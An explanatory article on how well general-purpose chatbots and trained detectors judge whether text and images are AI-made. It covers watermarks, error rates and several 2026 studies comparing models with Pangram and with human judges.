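# General-purpose chatbots as judges of whether text, images and video are AI-made

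## What happens when a chatbot is asked whether something is AI-made

A chatbot is a general-purpose language model that people use through conversation. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and Grok from xAI. Their makers trained them to answer all kinds of questions, and users now ask them whether a person or an AI system made an essay, photograph or video. Teachers ask about homework, editors about submissions, and lawyers about evidence. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism noted in the Columbia Journalism Review that people increasingly use tools such as Grok to check whether pictures they find online are fake.

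The chatbot usually replies fluently, often with a percentage and some reasons. In many cases it has only the words or the pixels to judge from.

### From the prompt to the verdict

Suppose a teacher pastes a 600-word essay into ChatGPT and asks whether AI wrote it. The software first divides the text into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough figure of three-quarters of an English word per token, so the essay is about 800 tokens long. The teacher's question and any earlier messages in the conversation are also turned into tokens. If the teacher mentions that the student has cheated before, the model receives that remark along with the essay. It does not receive the student's drafts, the document's edit history or the hours at which the student worked.

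Images go through a similar conversion. The software covers the image with small squares, called patches, and turns them into tokens. Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, gives Claude's patch size as 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 1,296 tokens. OpenAI's equivalent guide gives 32 by 32 pixels for many of its models. The software may shrink large images first. On Claude 4.7 and later models, an image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels is reduced to 2,576 by 1,449, less than half the original number of pixels, and loses fine detail. Claude uses only the first frame of an animated file.

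Both companies also state that their models do not process metadata, the information stored in a file alongside the picture, such as the camera model, date and editing software. The model therefore receives the same input from a photograph with a full record of its origin as from a copy without one.

The model then runs the tokens through its weights, the large set of numbers that training has adjusted. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the model predicts the next word in millions of sentences, and each round of training shifts the weights slightly towards better predictions. According to OpenAI, the trained model retains patterns, not copies of the training material. Features of an essay raise or lower the probability of each word in the reply, which makes "this looks AI-generated" a more or less likely answer. The model does this without looking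 up samples of AI writing, so it "compares" the essay with them only in a loose sense. Human readers know some of these features too. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions the "this isn't X, it's Y" construction and AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly".

A chatbot generates its reply one token at a time, with some randomness in the choice, so the same question can get a different answer on another day. In *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models 198 face portraits, a third of them real photographs, in June and July 2026. Fifteen days later, they gave four of the models exactly the same prompts again, at the setting that makes output most repeatable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on 1.5% of the portraits and GPT-5.4 on 11.6%. Some of these differences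 may reflect changes on the providers' side during the interval, but a user could not distinguish those from random variation.

The researchers in that experiment told each model to act as a careful image forensics evaluator and gave it four correctly labelled portraits. For each new portrait, the model had to answer "REAL" or "AI", state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and give its reasons in one short sentence. The model generates all three as text. The confidence number is therefore not a direct measurement of anything inside the model, and researchers have to test whether it matches the share of answers that are right. Because the reasons came after the verdict, they could not have contributed to it, although some models also generate hidden "reasoning" tokens before the visible answer starts. Ordinary users supply no labelled examples and phrase the question in their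 own way, so the scores from such experiments come from more controlled exchanges than most real ones.

### "Did you write this?"

Many users ask a chatbot whether it produced a particular piece of work, but the model has no record of its past output to check. Writing an essay for one user does not change the model's weights, and that conversation is not part of the input when another user asks about the essay later. The company may keep logs of conversations and may train later models on some of them, but a model learns patterns from its training data and does not keep a searchable archive of it.

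Models do not reliably recognise their own style either. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reports a test of 15 language models on their own output and that of others. None scored highest on its own texts, and there was no consistent advantage for self-detection.

OpenAI tells users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers about whether something is AI-generated, though its wording has softened. An older help page, *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?*, which was still online in July 2026, says that ChatGPT has no "knowledge" of what it generated or of what could be AI-generated, and that its replies to such questions "are random and have no basis in fact". The current wording is in *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, updated in late October 2026. It says that ChatGPT "can't reliably determine" whether a text is AI-generated or whether ChatGPT wrote it, and that it may make up answers,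 which "are not reliable evidence of authorship".

The newer version fits the evidence better. Recent models' answers are clearly not random, at least on the portraits that Kim and colleagues used, where the best models outscored adults in their twenties. But an answer can carry some information and still be far too weak to support an accusation. Anthropic warns more bluntly that Claude "cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated" and that developers should not rely on it to detect fakes. Yet in the same experiment, Claude Fable 5 flagged all 132 AI portraits, along with 22.7% of the real photographs. Company notices like these are advice about use and do not replace testing a particular model.

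### What the product adds to the model

A chatbot is a product built around a model, and the product may supply evidence that the model lacks. For example, OpenAI enables web search in ChatGPT by default. A search might find the suspect photograph in a newspaper from 2015, which would be much stronger evidence than any remark about skin texture.

The Gemini app can also look for a watermark, a visible or hidden mark that a generator places in its output. When a signed-in user uploads an image, video or sound file and asks "Is this AI-generated?", the app checks for SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, and for Content Credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin and editing. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the watermark check recognises only material from Google's own tools, although other companies have begun to use SynthID. Users get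 about ten image checks a day, and a video must run for less than 90 seconds.

Google also writes that a missing SynthID mark means Google's AI did not create or edit the picture or video. That is too strong, because Google acknowledges on the same page that repeated alterations can make the watermark undetectable. When Google introduced the check for video, it said that Gemini scans for the watermark and then uses "its own reasoning" to compose the reply. A reply can therefore include both a detected watermark and a general impression in the same paragraph, although the two deserve very different weight.

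### Four kinds of check

"AI detection" covers four procedures that rely on different evidence. Without added tools, a general-purpose chatbot gives an opinion about the visible content.

A trained detector is a program built only to tell AI-made from human-made material. Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin's tool are examples for text. Like a chatbot, a trained detector looks for patterns such as word choice in the finished item, but it has learned from examples labelled as AI-made or human-made. Its weakness is that those examples don't cover everything it may be asked to judge. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out that detectors learn from a subset of what language models can produce, probably the output of the most common and direct prompts. They conclude that a detector's result should serve as a reference, not as decisive proof. OpenAI reports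 that a text detector it tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, and adds that it cannot comment on the usefulness of other developers' tools (*How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*).

Watermark and metadata checks look for a mark added on purpose and ignore style. In text, the mark lies in the choice of words. After "The weather today was cold and", a model might equally well continue with "overcast" or "grey", and it normally uses a random number to choose between them. Anthropic explains that its watermark derives that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can test whether the word choices in a passage fit it. The method needs a reasonable length of text and some freedom of wording, so it works poorly on short answers,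 computer code and text that a model has only lightly proofread.

Text watermarks became common only in 2026, after the European Union's AI Act began to require providers to mark AI-generated content. As of late 2026, Claude's newer models mark their text worldwide, but ChatGPT marks its text only in the EU. Detection is far from complete. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, OpenAI's textGrain watermark was detectable in 69.0% of Spanish samples and 42.2% of Romanian ones, before the company strengthened the signal in the weaker languages. A teacher can't simply paste in an essay and check it, because OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved research, academic and similar institutions that study the technology, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for eligible organisations. OpenAI does offer a public page for checking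 images, sound files and PDFs, but the page covers only material from OpenAI's own tools.

A detected mark shows that a company's tool probably processed the item, but not that the tool wrote it. For example, if a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word. A missing mark shows very little, since heavy paraphrasing can erase a text watermark and a screenshot removes metadata.

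Provenance records are evidence of an item's history, such as signed metadata, drafts, timestamps and a documented chain of custody. They can support a claim that something is genuine, which a search for AI watermarks cannot do. Some camera makers and news organisations use Content Credentials for this purpose.

A forensic specialist starts from the original file if possible, and combines evidence from its metadata, traces of editing software, lighting and shadows, and any earlier copies found by reverse image search. Google recommends simple versions of these steps to ordinary users. The specialist also documents the work so that someone else can repeat it and dispute it. Telling a chatbot that it is a forensics evaluator, as Kim and colleagues did, does not give it the original file.

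### Counting the errors

Testers must know the right answer to count a chatbot's errors, but Geng and Poibeau found no consistent definition of "LLM-generated text" in the research literature. One definition they quote covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a human essay after an AI grammar check. Most tests avoid this problem by using items that are entirely human-made or entirely AI-made.

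A judge's false-positive rate is the share of genuine items it calls AI-made, and its false-negative rate is the share of AI-made items it calls genuine. The table gives invented results for two judges, each assessing 100 genuine and 100 AI-made items.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made items called AI-made | 80 | 90 |
| AI-made items called genuine | 20 | 10 |
| Genuine items called AI-made | 10 | 20 |
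| Genuine items called genuine | 90 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.22 | −0.22 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on genuine items and its accuracy on AI-made items. It keeps a poor judge from scoring well just because most of the sample is of one kind. If 95 items in 100 are genuine, a judge that calls everything genuine is right 95% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

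The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates the ability to tell two things apart from the habit of favouring one answer. Write H for the share of AI-made items that the judge flags, F for the false-positive rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

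For Judge A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d' of 2.12 and a c of +0.22. A d' of zero means the judge does no better than guessing. In the study by Kim and colleagues, adults in their twenties averaged a d' of 2.33 on the portraits. When unsure, a judge with a positive c leans towards "genuine", and one with a negative c leans towards "AI-made".

Judges A and B distinguish the items equally well and have the same balanced accuracy. But B wrongly flags twice as many genuine items, which matters a great deal if the items are student essays. A judge's false-positive rate alone doesn't give the chance that a flagged item is genuine, because that also depends on what share of the checked items are AI-made.

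### Which model answered

Each of these figures applies to one model at one date, and a name such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude" covers several models at once. In June 2026 Kim and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 86.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced model, and 64.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, the more expensive flagship from the same company. Opus called more than two-thirds of the real photographs AI-made. A teacher who reports only that "Claude" flagged a picture has left out the most important detail, which is the specific model used.

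Users may not know which model they have. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that free users would get GPT-5.6 Luna by default, while Plus and Pro subscribers would get the update to the larger GPT-5.6 Sol (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT can also switch models when a user reaches a usage limit. Under the rules OpenAI published for the earlier GPT-5.5, Plus and Go subscribers who sent 160 messages within three hours dropped to a smaller version until the limit reset. Someone checking a large batch of essays could therefore have had different models judge essays from the same class.

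The same model's verdicts can also change with its settings. The August update gave subscribers a slider for how much computation ChatGPT uses before replying. When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort setting to the maximum, 6.6% of its verdicts changed, and its balanced accuracy rose from 92.8% to 94.3%.

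## How well chatbots judge text

The first tests of chatbots as judges of text found large, lopsided errors. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2024), by Amrita Bhattacharjee and Huan Liu, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early versions of ChatGPT, on a mixture of human-written and machine-generated articles. GPT-3.5 recognised most of the human articles but missed most of the machine-generated ones, while GPT-4 called almost everything machine-generated.

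Two large studies from the second half of 2026 report far better results. The best models now make few errors on text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. They do less well when a person and a model both contributed to a text, partly because people disagree about the right answer.

### Fifteen models judging one another

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, from September 2026, traces the improvement across three generations of models. The researchers reused 1,000 human texts from M4GT-Bench, a public collection, and the matching prompts from a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues. A typical prompt was to explain the ideal gas law in 150 to 300 words. Fifteen models each answered all 1,000 prompts, and then each model judged all 16,000 texts, 1,000 by humans and 15,000 by AI. They had to decide whether a language model or a human produced the text, answer "human" or "machine",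 and explain the decision. After excluding the 2.7% of replies that were empty or garbled, the researchers had 233,428 verdicts.

| Release period of the judges | Number of models | Mean accuracy | Human texts called AI-made | AI texts called human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 2 | 52.0% | 13.0% | 82–84% |
| 2024–25 | 5 | 60.5% | 36.5% | 40–48% |
| 2026 | 8 | 93.7% | 3.6% | 6–13% |

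The ranges in the last column reflect the age of the model that wrote the text. The 2026 judges missed 13.4% of the texts by other 2026 models but only 6 to 7% of those by older models. The age of the judge mattered much more.

The typical error changed along with the accuracy. The oldest models leaned heavily towards "human". GPT-3.5 labelled all 140 texts in one subsample human, although 120 were AI-made. The middle generation had high average rates of both kinds of error, but these averages combine models that erred in opposite directions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B labelled nearly every text human, while GPT-4o, judging by its accuracy figures, flagged about 44% of the human texts as AI-made. People who used ChatGPT as a detector in 2024 and found that it flagged human writing were probably seeing a real tendency of that model.

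The 2026 models still differ widely in accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 99.2%, Kimi K2.6 98.9%, GPT-5.5 98.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 96.3%, but three Chinese models, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached only 84 to 85%. Claude Opus 4.7 missed almost no AI text but mistook about 6% of the human texts for AI.

The highest scores probably overstate the models' ability somewhat. M4GT-Bench has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its human texts. The AI texts also followed a fixed instruction to write continuous prose without headings or lists, while some human texts contained errors from being copied off the web. GPT-5.5 explained one correct "human" verdict by pointing to gaps that looked like extraction errors, which a student's essay would not contain.

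### Recognising a model's own writing

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether a model can recognise its own text, and the literature review in the same study lists contradictory findings. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own output more often than chance. Bai and colleagues tested ten models in 2025 and found that they rarely could. Those models tended to attribute high-quality text to the GPT and Claude families, regardless of its source. Ji and colleagues, also in 2025, reported a clear advantage for self-detection in all six models they tested. In a small comparison by Caiado and Hahsler, ChatGPT and Google's Bard recognised their own text but Claude did not.

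*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* compared each of 15 models' accuracy on its own texts with its accuracy on texts by other models of the same generation, so that a model did not score better merely because older models' texts are easier to detect. The 2026 models averaged 91.3% on their own texts and 91.5% on their contemporaries'. MiMo-V2.5-Pro did 5.9 percentage points better on its own texts, Claude Opus 4.7 did 0.9 points better and GPT-5.5 did 0.1 points better, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did 5.1 points worse and GLM-5.1 did 5.8 points worse. The researchers also checked whether hidden watermarks might explain the gains, but the models that did better on their own texts were not consistently the ones whose makers had announced watermarking.

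Users who ask "Did you write this?" often want to know which company's model produced a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds, then asked five models to name the source of each one. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for nearly all of them. The judges were no better at recognising texts from their own model family. Opus 5.5, for example, recognised 95.7% of Claude's texts and 97.7% of OpenAI's.

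Those percentages are the share of each company's texts that the judge identified correctly. An answer of "Claude" was much less reliable. When Fable 5.2 named Anthropic, it was correct only 51% of the time, because it also credited Claude with many texts from smaller companies, including at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3. Desai and colleagues connect this to reports that Chinese developers trained their models on Claude's output, and some of the texts do share Claude's habits, such as spaces around dashes. Fable 5.2 named the exact version correctly for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The judges also knew that every text in this test was AI-made, so a human author was never a possible answer. If Claude tells a user that Claude wrote an essay, that is therefore very weak evidence that it did.

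### A direct comparison with Pangram

The main experiment by Desai and colleagues is the most thorough test so far of chatbots against a trained detector. It separates a text's *ideas* (what the author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation) from its *prose* (the wording). The question "Is this AI?" does not distinguish between them. A person or a model can supply either one, so there are four combinations.

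Each model received one document and one long prompt, with no web access, tools or sample texts. The prompt required the model to list every major feature of the text, and for each feature to quote a passage, state whether it pointed to a human or an AI, rate its strength and give a reason. The model then had to weigh the evidence and name the deciding factor. Finally, it gave two estimates from 0 to 1, one for the share of the ideas that AI had supplied and one for the share of the prose. The researchers counted any estimate of 0.5 or higher as AI.

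The documents came from 24 public datasets of student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction, web pages, academic papers and other writing. After the team removed ambiguous items and those that at least one model had failed to answer, 36,427 remained. Of these, 11,689 were fully human and 16,149 fully AI-made. In another 8,539, AI had put a person's ideas into words, and in the last 50 a person had written up ideas that came from AI. Ten models judged the whole collection. All 72 models in the study, from 13 companies, judged a sample of 860 documents.

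The table gives the share of correct verdicts on prose for some of the models that judged the full collection.

| Judge | Fully human | Fully AI-made | Human ideas in AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.2% | 90.2% | 38.5% |
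| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.9% | 89.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 81.8% | 91.1% | 68.3% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9% | 96.7% | not scored |

The top three models match Pangram 4.1, the trained detector, in the first two columns. The bottom rows matter just as much to ordinary users, who often have a small, cheap model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite mistook more than one in six human texts for AI-made ones.

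The researchers looked more closely at false accusations using 9,687 English documents whose human authorship they trusted. Pangram flagged none of these, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about ten, or 0.10%. The difference between zero errors and one is not meaningful, because a detector with a true error rate of 3 in 10,000 would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on a set this size. All four rates are very low, but the cheap open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 2.15%, about twenty times as many as Opus.

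Claude Fable 5.2 was too expensive to run on everything, but on the 860-document sample it had the best average over the four combinations, with 94% on prose and 97% on ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55% and 54%, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, averaged 75% and 80%. Accuracy closely tracked the models' general ability, so there is no sign that they needed training for detection. Desai and colleagues conclude that the magazine Granta "was not naive, but just a few months early" in asking Claude about a prize-winning story, a decision that people mocked in May 2026.

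Not all users have benefited equally from this gain. GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI made the default model for free accounts in August, correctly labelled the prose of 80.7% of the sample, compared with 92.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The chatbots are cheaper, though. At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram costs $376.

The team had interests on several sides. One author, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram Labs, which also gave credits for the research. Another works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and several helped to build IdeaLens, a trained detector of AI ideas that the study uses for comparison. The finding that general-purpose chatbots match Pangram at a fraction of the price hardly helps Pangram's business, so bias in the company's favour is less of a concern there. Pangram's influence matters more in one follow-up test, which used its own verdicts as the answer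 key.

### Texts newer than the models

A model might do well on a public dataset because its training data included the texts, or even the labels. Desai and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

The first check used 200 short stories from after the training cutoffs of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Fifty were human stories that 20 venues published in early October 2026, and the rest covered the other three combinations of human and AI work. Accuracy on prose was 98.7% for Opus and 96.5% for Sol, compared with 99.2% and 98.1% on the older fiction. Memory of the datasets therefore can't explain much of the result, at least for stories.

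The second check was less reassuring. It used 1,000 American news articles and op-eds from 10 and 11 November 2026. Nobody knew for certain which were AI-written, so the researchers compared the models' verdicts with those of Pangram, which labelled 812 articles human and 188 AI. Claude Fable 5.2 agreed with Pangram most often, on 97.6% of the articles. Of the articles Pangram labelled human, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% as AI, Fable 5.2 flagged 1.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.4%. The highest rate for a frontier model was 5.0%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 20.6%.

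For Opus, 3.4% is more than thirty times its rate on the trusted English documents. Some of the flagged articles may really be AI-made, and Pangram wrong about them. The paper also suggests that some came from newer models whose style the judges did not know. Of the 188 articles that Pangram called AI-made, Opus judged 23% to be human and Carbon 22%, although both caught more than 97% of the AI texts in the benchmark. The test can't show who was right, because the articles' true origins are unknown. It does show that judges with almost identical benchmark scores can disagree about current news, where an editor is most likely to use them.

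A third test, by Fein, appeared on 30 September 2026 among the *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* of Vals AI, a company that runs independent tests of AI models. Fein used private writing samples, which models are unlikely to have seen in training, and designed the test to make detection difficult. According to Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were also competitive with commercial detectors in this test. This result, from a separate team using different material, supports the main one.

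Dates inside a text can also mislead a model, because an AI rewrite of an old article keeps the old dates. The model may label a document that mentions 2019 as human on the grounds that it must be older than ChatGPT. This argument appeared in 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts, where the conclusion was correct. When the same argument appeared in its explanations for AI prose built on human ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

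To find out whether the dates were causing the errors, the researchers changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026 and asked the models to judge them again. Opus changed four of its 190 verdicts on prose, as many as when it judged the unchanged documents twice. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon were similarly steady. These models therefore seem to mention the date in support of a verdict they would have reached anyway. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did depend on dates, and 29 of its verdicts on ideas switched from human to AI when the years were changed. This test did not cover the opposite change, where someone adds a false old date to a new AI text to make it pass as human.

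### When a person and a model both contributed

Even Claude Fable 5.2 scores only 81% on AI prose built on human ideas, compared with 96.5% on fully AI-made text and 100% on fully human text. Such prose makes up about a third of the mixed 860-document sample, which explains why the same model can do well in one study and much worse in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.2% in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, where every text was wholly human or wholly AI-made, but 81.7% on prose in the mixed sample. GPT-5.5 scored 98.8% and 88.4%, respectively.

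Part of this drop comes from a dispute over definitions. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, however light the edit. In one of their datasets, the lightest version changes a median of 2% of the words, or ten words in a 500-word essay. Many readers would say that a human still wrote that essay, but a judge that agrees with them is scored as wrong. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold, which it estimates from overlapping sequences of words. Because the two rules give the same document different labels, the researchers did not score Pangram on these documents, so its comparison with chatbots leaves out the most disputed kind of text.

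Geng and Poibeau found that the research literature lacks an agreed definition, and the same problem appears in public disputes. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) starts with a post by the investor David Sacks that Pangram called entirely AI-generated. Sacks replied that AI detectors are bogus. Ronacher considers Pangram's rate of false accusations low, but adds that people who use a language model as a writing assistant will find their posts labelled 100% AI even though they "don't feel like they are".

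He then tried to recreate the post. With a model's help, he turned its content into a prompt specifying the topic, context, structure and length, and gave the prompt to Claude Opus 5. He thought the result read as entirely AI-generated. This isn't evidence of how Sacks wrote the original, but it illustrates how someone can decide in detail what a text should say and still end up with wording that is all the model's. That person could sincerely claim to have written the post, and someone else could just as sincerely say that AI wrote it.

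A magazine that wants only human sentences needs to know who wrote the prose, while a teacher who lets students polish their grammar with AI but expects them to think for themselves needs to know whose ideas they are. In the full collection, the best models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon) correctly credited a human with the ideas in 97 to 98% of the texts where AI had supplied only the prose.

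AI ideas are harder to detect when a person has put them into their own words. If a student asks a chatbot for an argument and then writes it up alone, a check of the wording will correctly identify a human writer. The only data on this come from 50 short stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 detected the AI ideas in 49 of them, Claude Opus 5.5 in 32 and Gemini 4 Argon in 15. Fable's result is striking, but 50 stories from one dataset are too few to base an essay policy on.

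### Informal, short and non-English text

Models are more likely to judge text as human-written when it contains errors or informal language. In one example from Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a fable about a lantern and a firefly to a person because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size". By the same reasoning, a model has less evidence that a careful writer, or one who uses a grammar checker, is human.

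A casual tone can lead chatbots to judge AI text as human. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* compares GPT-4o's verdicts on six AI-written answers to a prompt about academic pressure. GPT-4o called four of them human, citing their empathy and conversational language, and flagged two whose dialogue had a more regular structure. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Russell and colleagues in which contractions and colloquial phrases led even practised readers to accept AI text as human, while words such as "delve" and "crucial" contributed to their mistaking human text for AI. GPT-4o is an old model and six answers are only an illustration, but a casual tone is weak evidence of human authorship because users can ask a chatbot for a chatty style.

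The best judges in the 15-model study got about 99% of texts right, even though most of the texts had a target length of only 150 to 300 words. Documents in the larger collection average 751 words. These results may not hold for a two-sentence product review or a comment under a video, which gives a judge far fewer word choices to examine. When asked to name the company behind an AI text, Gemini 4 Argon was right for 94.7% of texts between 500 and 999 words and about 99% of longer ones, although the longer texts also differed in genre.

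The headline rates of false accusation apply only to English, since all 9,687 trusted documents are in English. Desai and colleagues set aside another 2,002 human documents, including all the non-English ones, because they suspected that some contained machine translation or AI-written additions. Their results for the whole collection still include these documents, so rough rates for the 2,002 can be worked out by subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about 5% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 about 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon about 2% and Pangram less than 1%.

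If the suspicion is correct, some of those flags are justified. But the chatbots flag these texts many times more often than trusted English text, and nobody has shown that contamination explains the whole difference. A school that checks essays in Polish or Hindi can't assume an error rate of 1 in 1,000, let alone 1 in 10,000.

A 2023 study by Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of that time were biased against people who write English as a second language. The newer evidence is encouraging. The 24 datasets include 657 essays by English learners. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one human-written text as AI-made in the entire English set, so it flagged at most one of the learners' essays in that set.

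### How the wording of the question changes the answer

Few users write a prompt like the one in the large study. Desai and colleagues tested how much the prompt mattered by giving GPT-6.1 Sol about 5,500 documents under four prompts. The first was a bare question, and each later prompt added to the one before.

| Prompt | Accuracy on ideas | Human ideas called AI | Accuracy on prose | Human prose called AI |
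|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 85.0% | 22.9% | 88.3% | 3.4% |
| With definitions | 92.0% | 11.3% | 88.8% | 3.8% |
| With structured reasoning | 96.6% | 3.4% | 88.5% | 3.2% |
| Ideas and prose together | 97.0% | 2.2% | 89.8% | 3.3% |

The elaborate prompt hardly helped chatbots tell whether the wording of prose came from a machine. This agrees with the 15-model study, in which the best models reached about 99% with a short, plain instruction.

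The prompt made a large difference to how well the model judged whether ideas came from a human or an AI. When asked only the bare question, the model wrongly credited AI with the ideas in more than a fifth of the texts whose ideas were human. Many of these texts had AI prose, and the model apparently took the wording as evidence that the ideas were also AI-made. Defining the two terms halved the error, and requiring the model to give evidence before its verdict reduced it further.

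False-positive rates like those in the last column depend heavily on which human texts are tested. With the same final prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol called 3.3% of the human prose here AI-made, but 0.10% of the trusted English documents, a roughly thirtyfold difference. Changing the prompt barely affected the rate.

Comparisons between prompts also need difficult texts, since an easy test leaves little room for improvement. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs found that frontier models scored 95% on a set of 100 questions, and so built a harder set from texts that another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, had misjudged twice in a row (3,503 AI-made and 763 human). The blogger then used equal numbers of each to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judge better with up to eight labelled examples in the prompt. Because the texts were selected for difficulty, scores on them will be lower than on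 ordinary text and don't estimate how often a model is wrong about a typical essay.

Asking for a share instead of a yes or no lets the user choose the cutoff. At the standard cutoff of 0.5, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 93.0% of the AI prose, including lightly edited texts. A lower cutoff, set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of human texts, would raise that to 96.1%. It would also allow about ten times as many false accusations, which is a poor trade for a school but perhaps a reasonable one for a website that only wants to filter spam.

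## How well chatbots judge photographs

Chatbots have a more uneven record on photographs than on text. In one July 2026 test, the best model clearly outscored adults in their twenties at telling AI-made portraits from real ones. Another test that month used small, compressed and partly altered pictures, and five of the seven chatbots missed more than 60% of the fakes.

### What a chatbot can see in a picture

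A chatbot that accepts images runs on a vision-language model, which has learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures what faces, rooms and shadows usually look like. It may detect skin without pores, light falling from two directions, or glasses with one arm missing. A trained image detector often relies instead on patterns, invisible to people, that image generators leave in the values of neighbouring pixels.

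*Is ChatGPT the key to stopping deepfakes?* (Dinki, 2024) describes an early study in which a University at Buffalo team gave thousands of real and AI-made faces to Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V was right 79.5% of the time on faces from latent diffusion models and 77.2% on faces from StyleGAN, an older type of generator. Trained detectors of the time scored in the mid- to high 90s. Siwei Lyu, who led the study, said the gap was partly because GPT-4V looked only for things that made no sense in the scene and missed statistical patterns in the pixels that people can't see. GPT-4V usually refused to answer when asked directly whether AI had made a photograph.

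A chatbot can learn to detect generated images from the pixels it receives. *DFBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open model, InternVL2.5, which flagged only 5.0% of the images from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as AI-made. After further training on labelled examples, it flagged 99.8%. The evidence was in the images, but the model's general training had not taught it what to look for.

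Pixel statistics are also fragile. *FAIR* (2026) explains that JPEG compression, which is common when people share images, destroys fine texture. In *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), heavy compression cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 52.3%, barely above chance. Odd anatomy and wrong shadows survive compression better, so in principle a chatbot could outperform a trained classifier on heavily compressed images.

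### People and models on the same portraits

The portrait experiment by Kim and colleagues is the best comparison with human judges. It used 70 photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of portraits. ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each described every photograph and then generated a new portrait from the description. The researchers put a small white patch over the bottom-right corner of every image, real or AI-made, to hide any mark that could reveal its origin.

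Between August 2025 and February 2026, 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69 each practised on four portraits and then judged 20 more, half of them real. They were right 85.2% of the time on average, but accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among people in their sixties. The models received the same four practice portraits as labelled examples, and the researchers weighted the models' scores to match the mix of portraits that people saw.

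None of the 14 models tested in June 2026 clearly beat young adults. GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL each scored 87.1%, with a margin of error of about four points. Four weeks later the researchers tested five new releases, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% (95% confidence interval 89.8 to 95.8%). They repeated the test with five other sets of labelled examples, because the choice of examples affects the verdicts. Sol then averaged 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 averaged 91.9%, while no June model averaged more than 84.5%.

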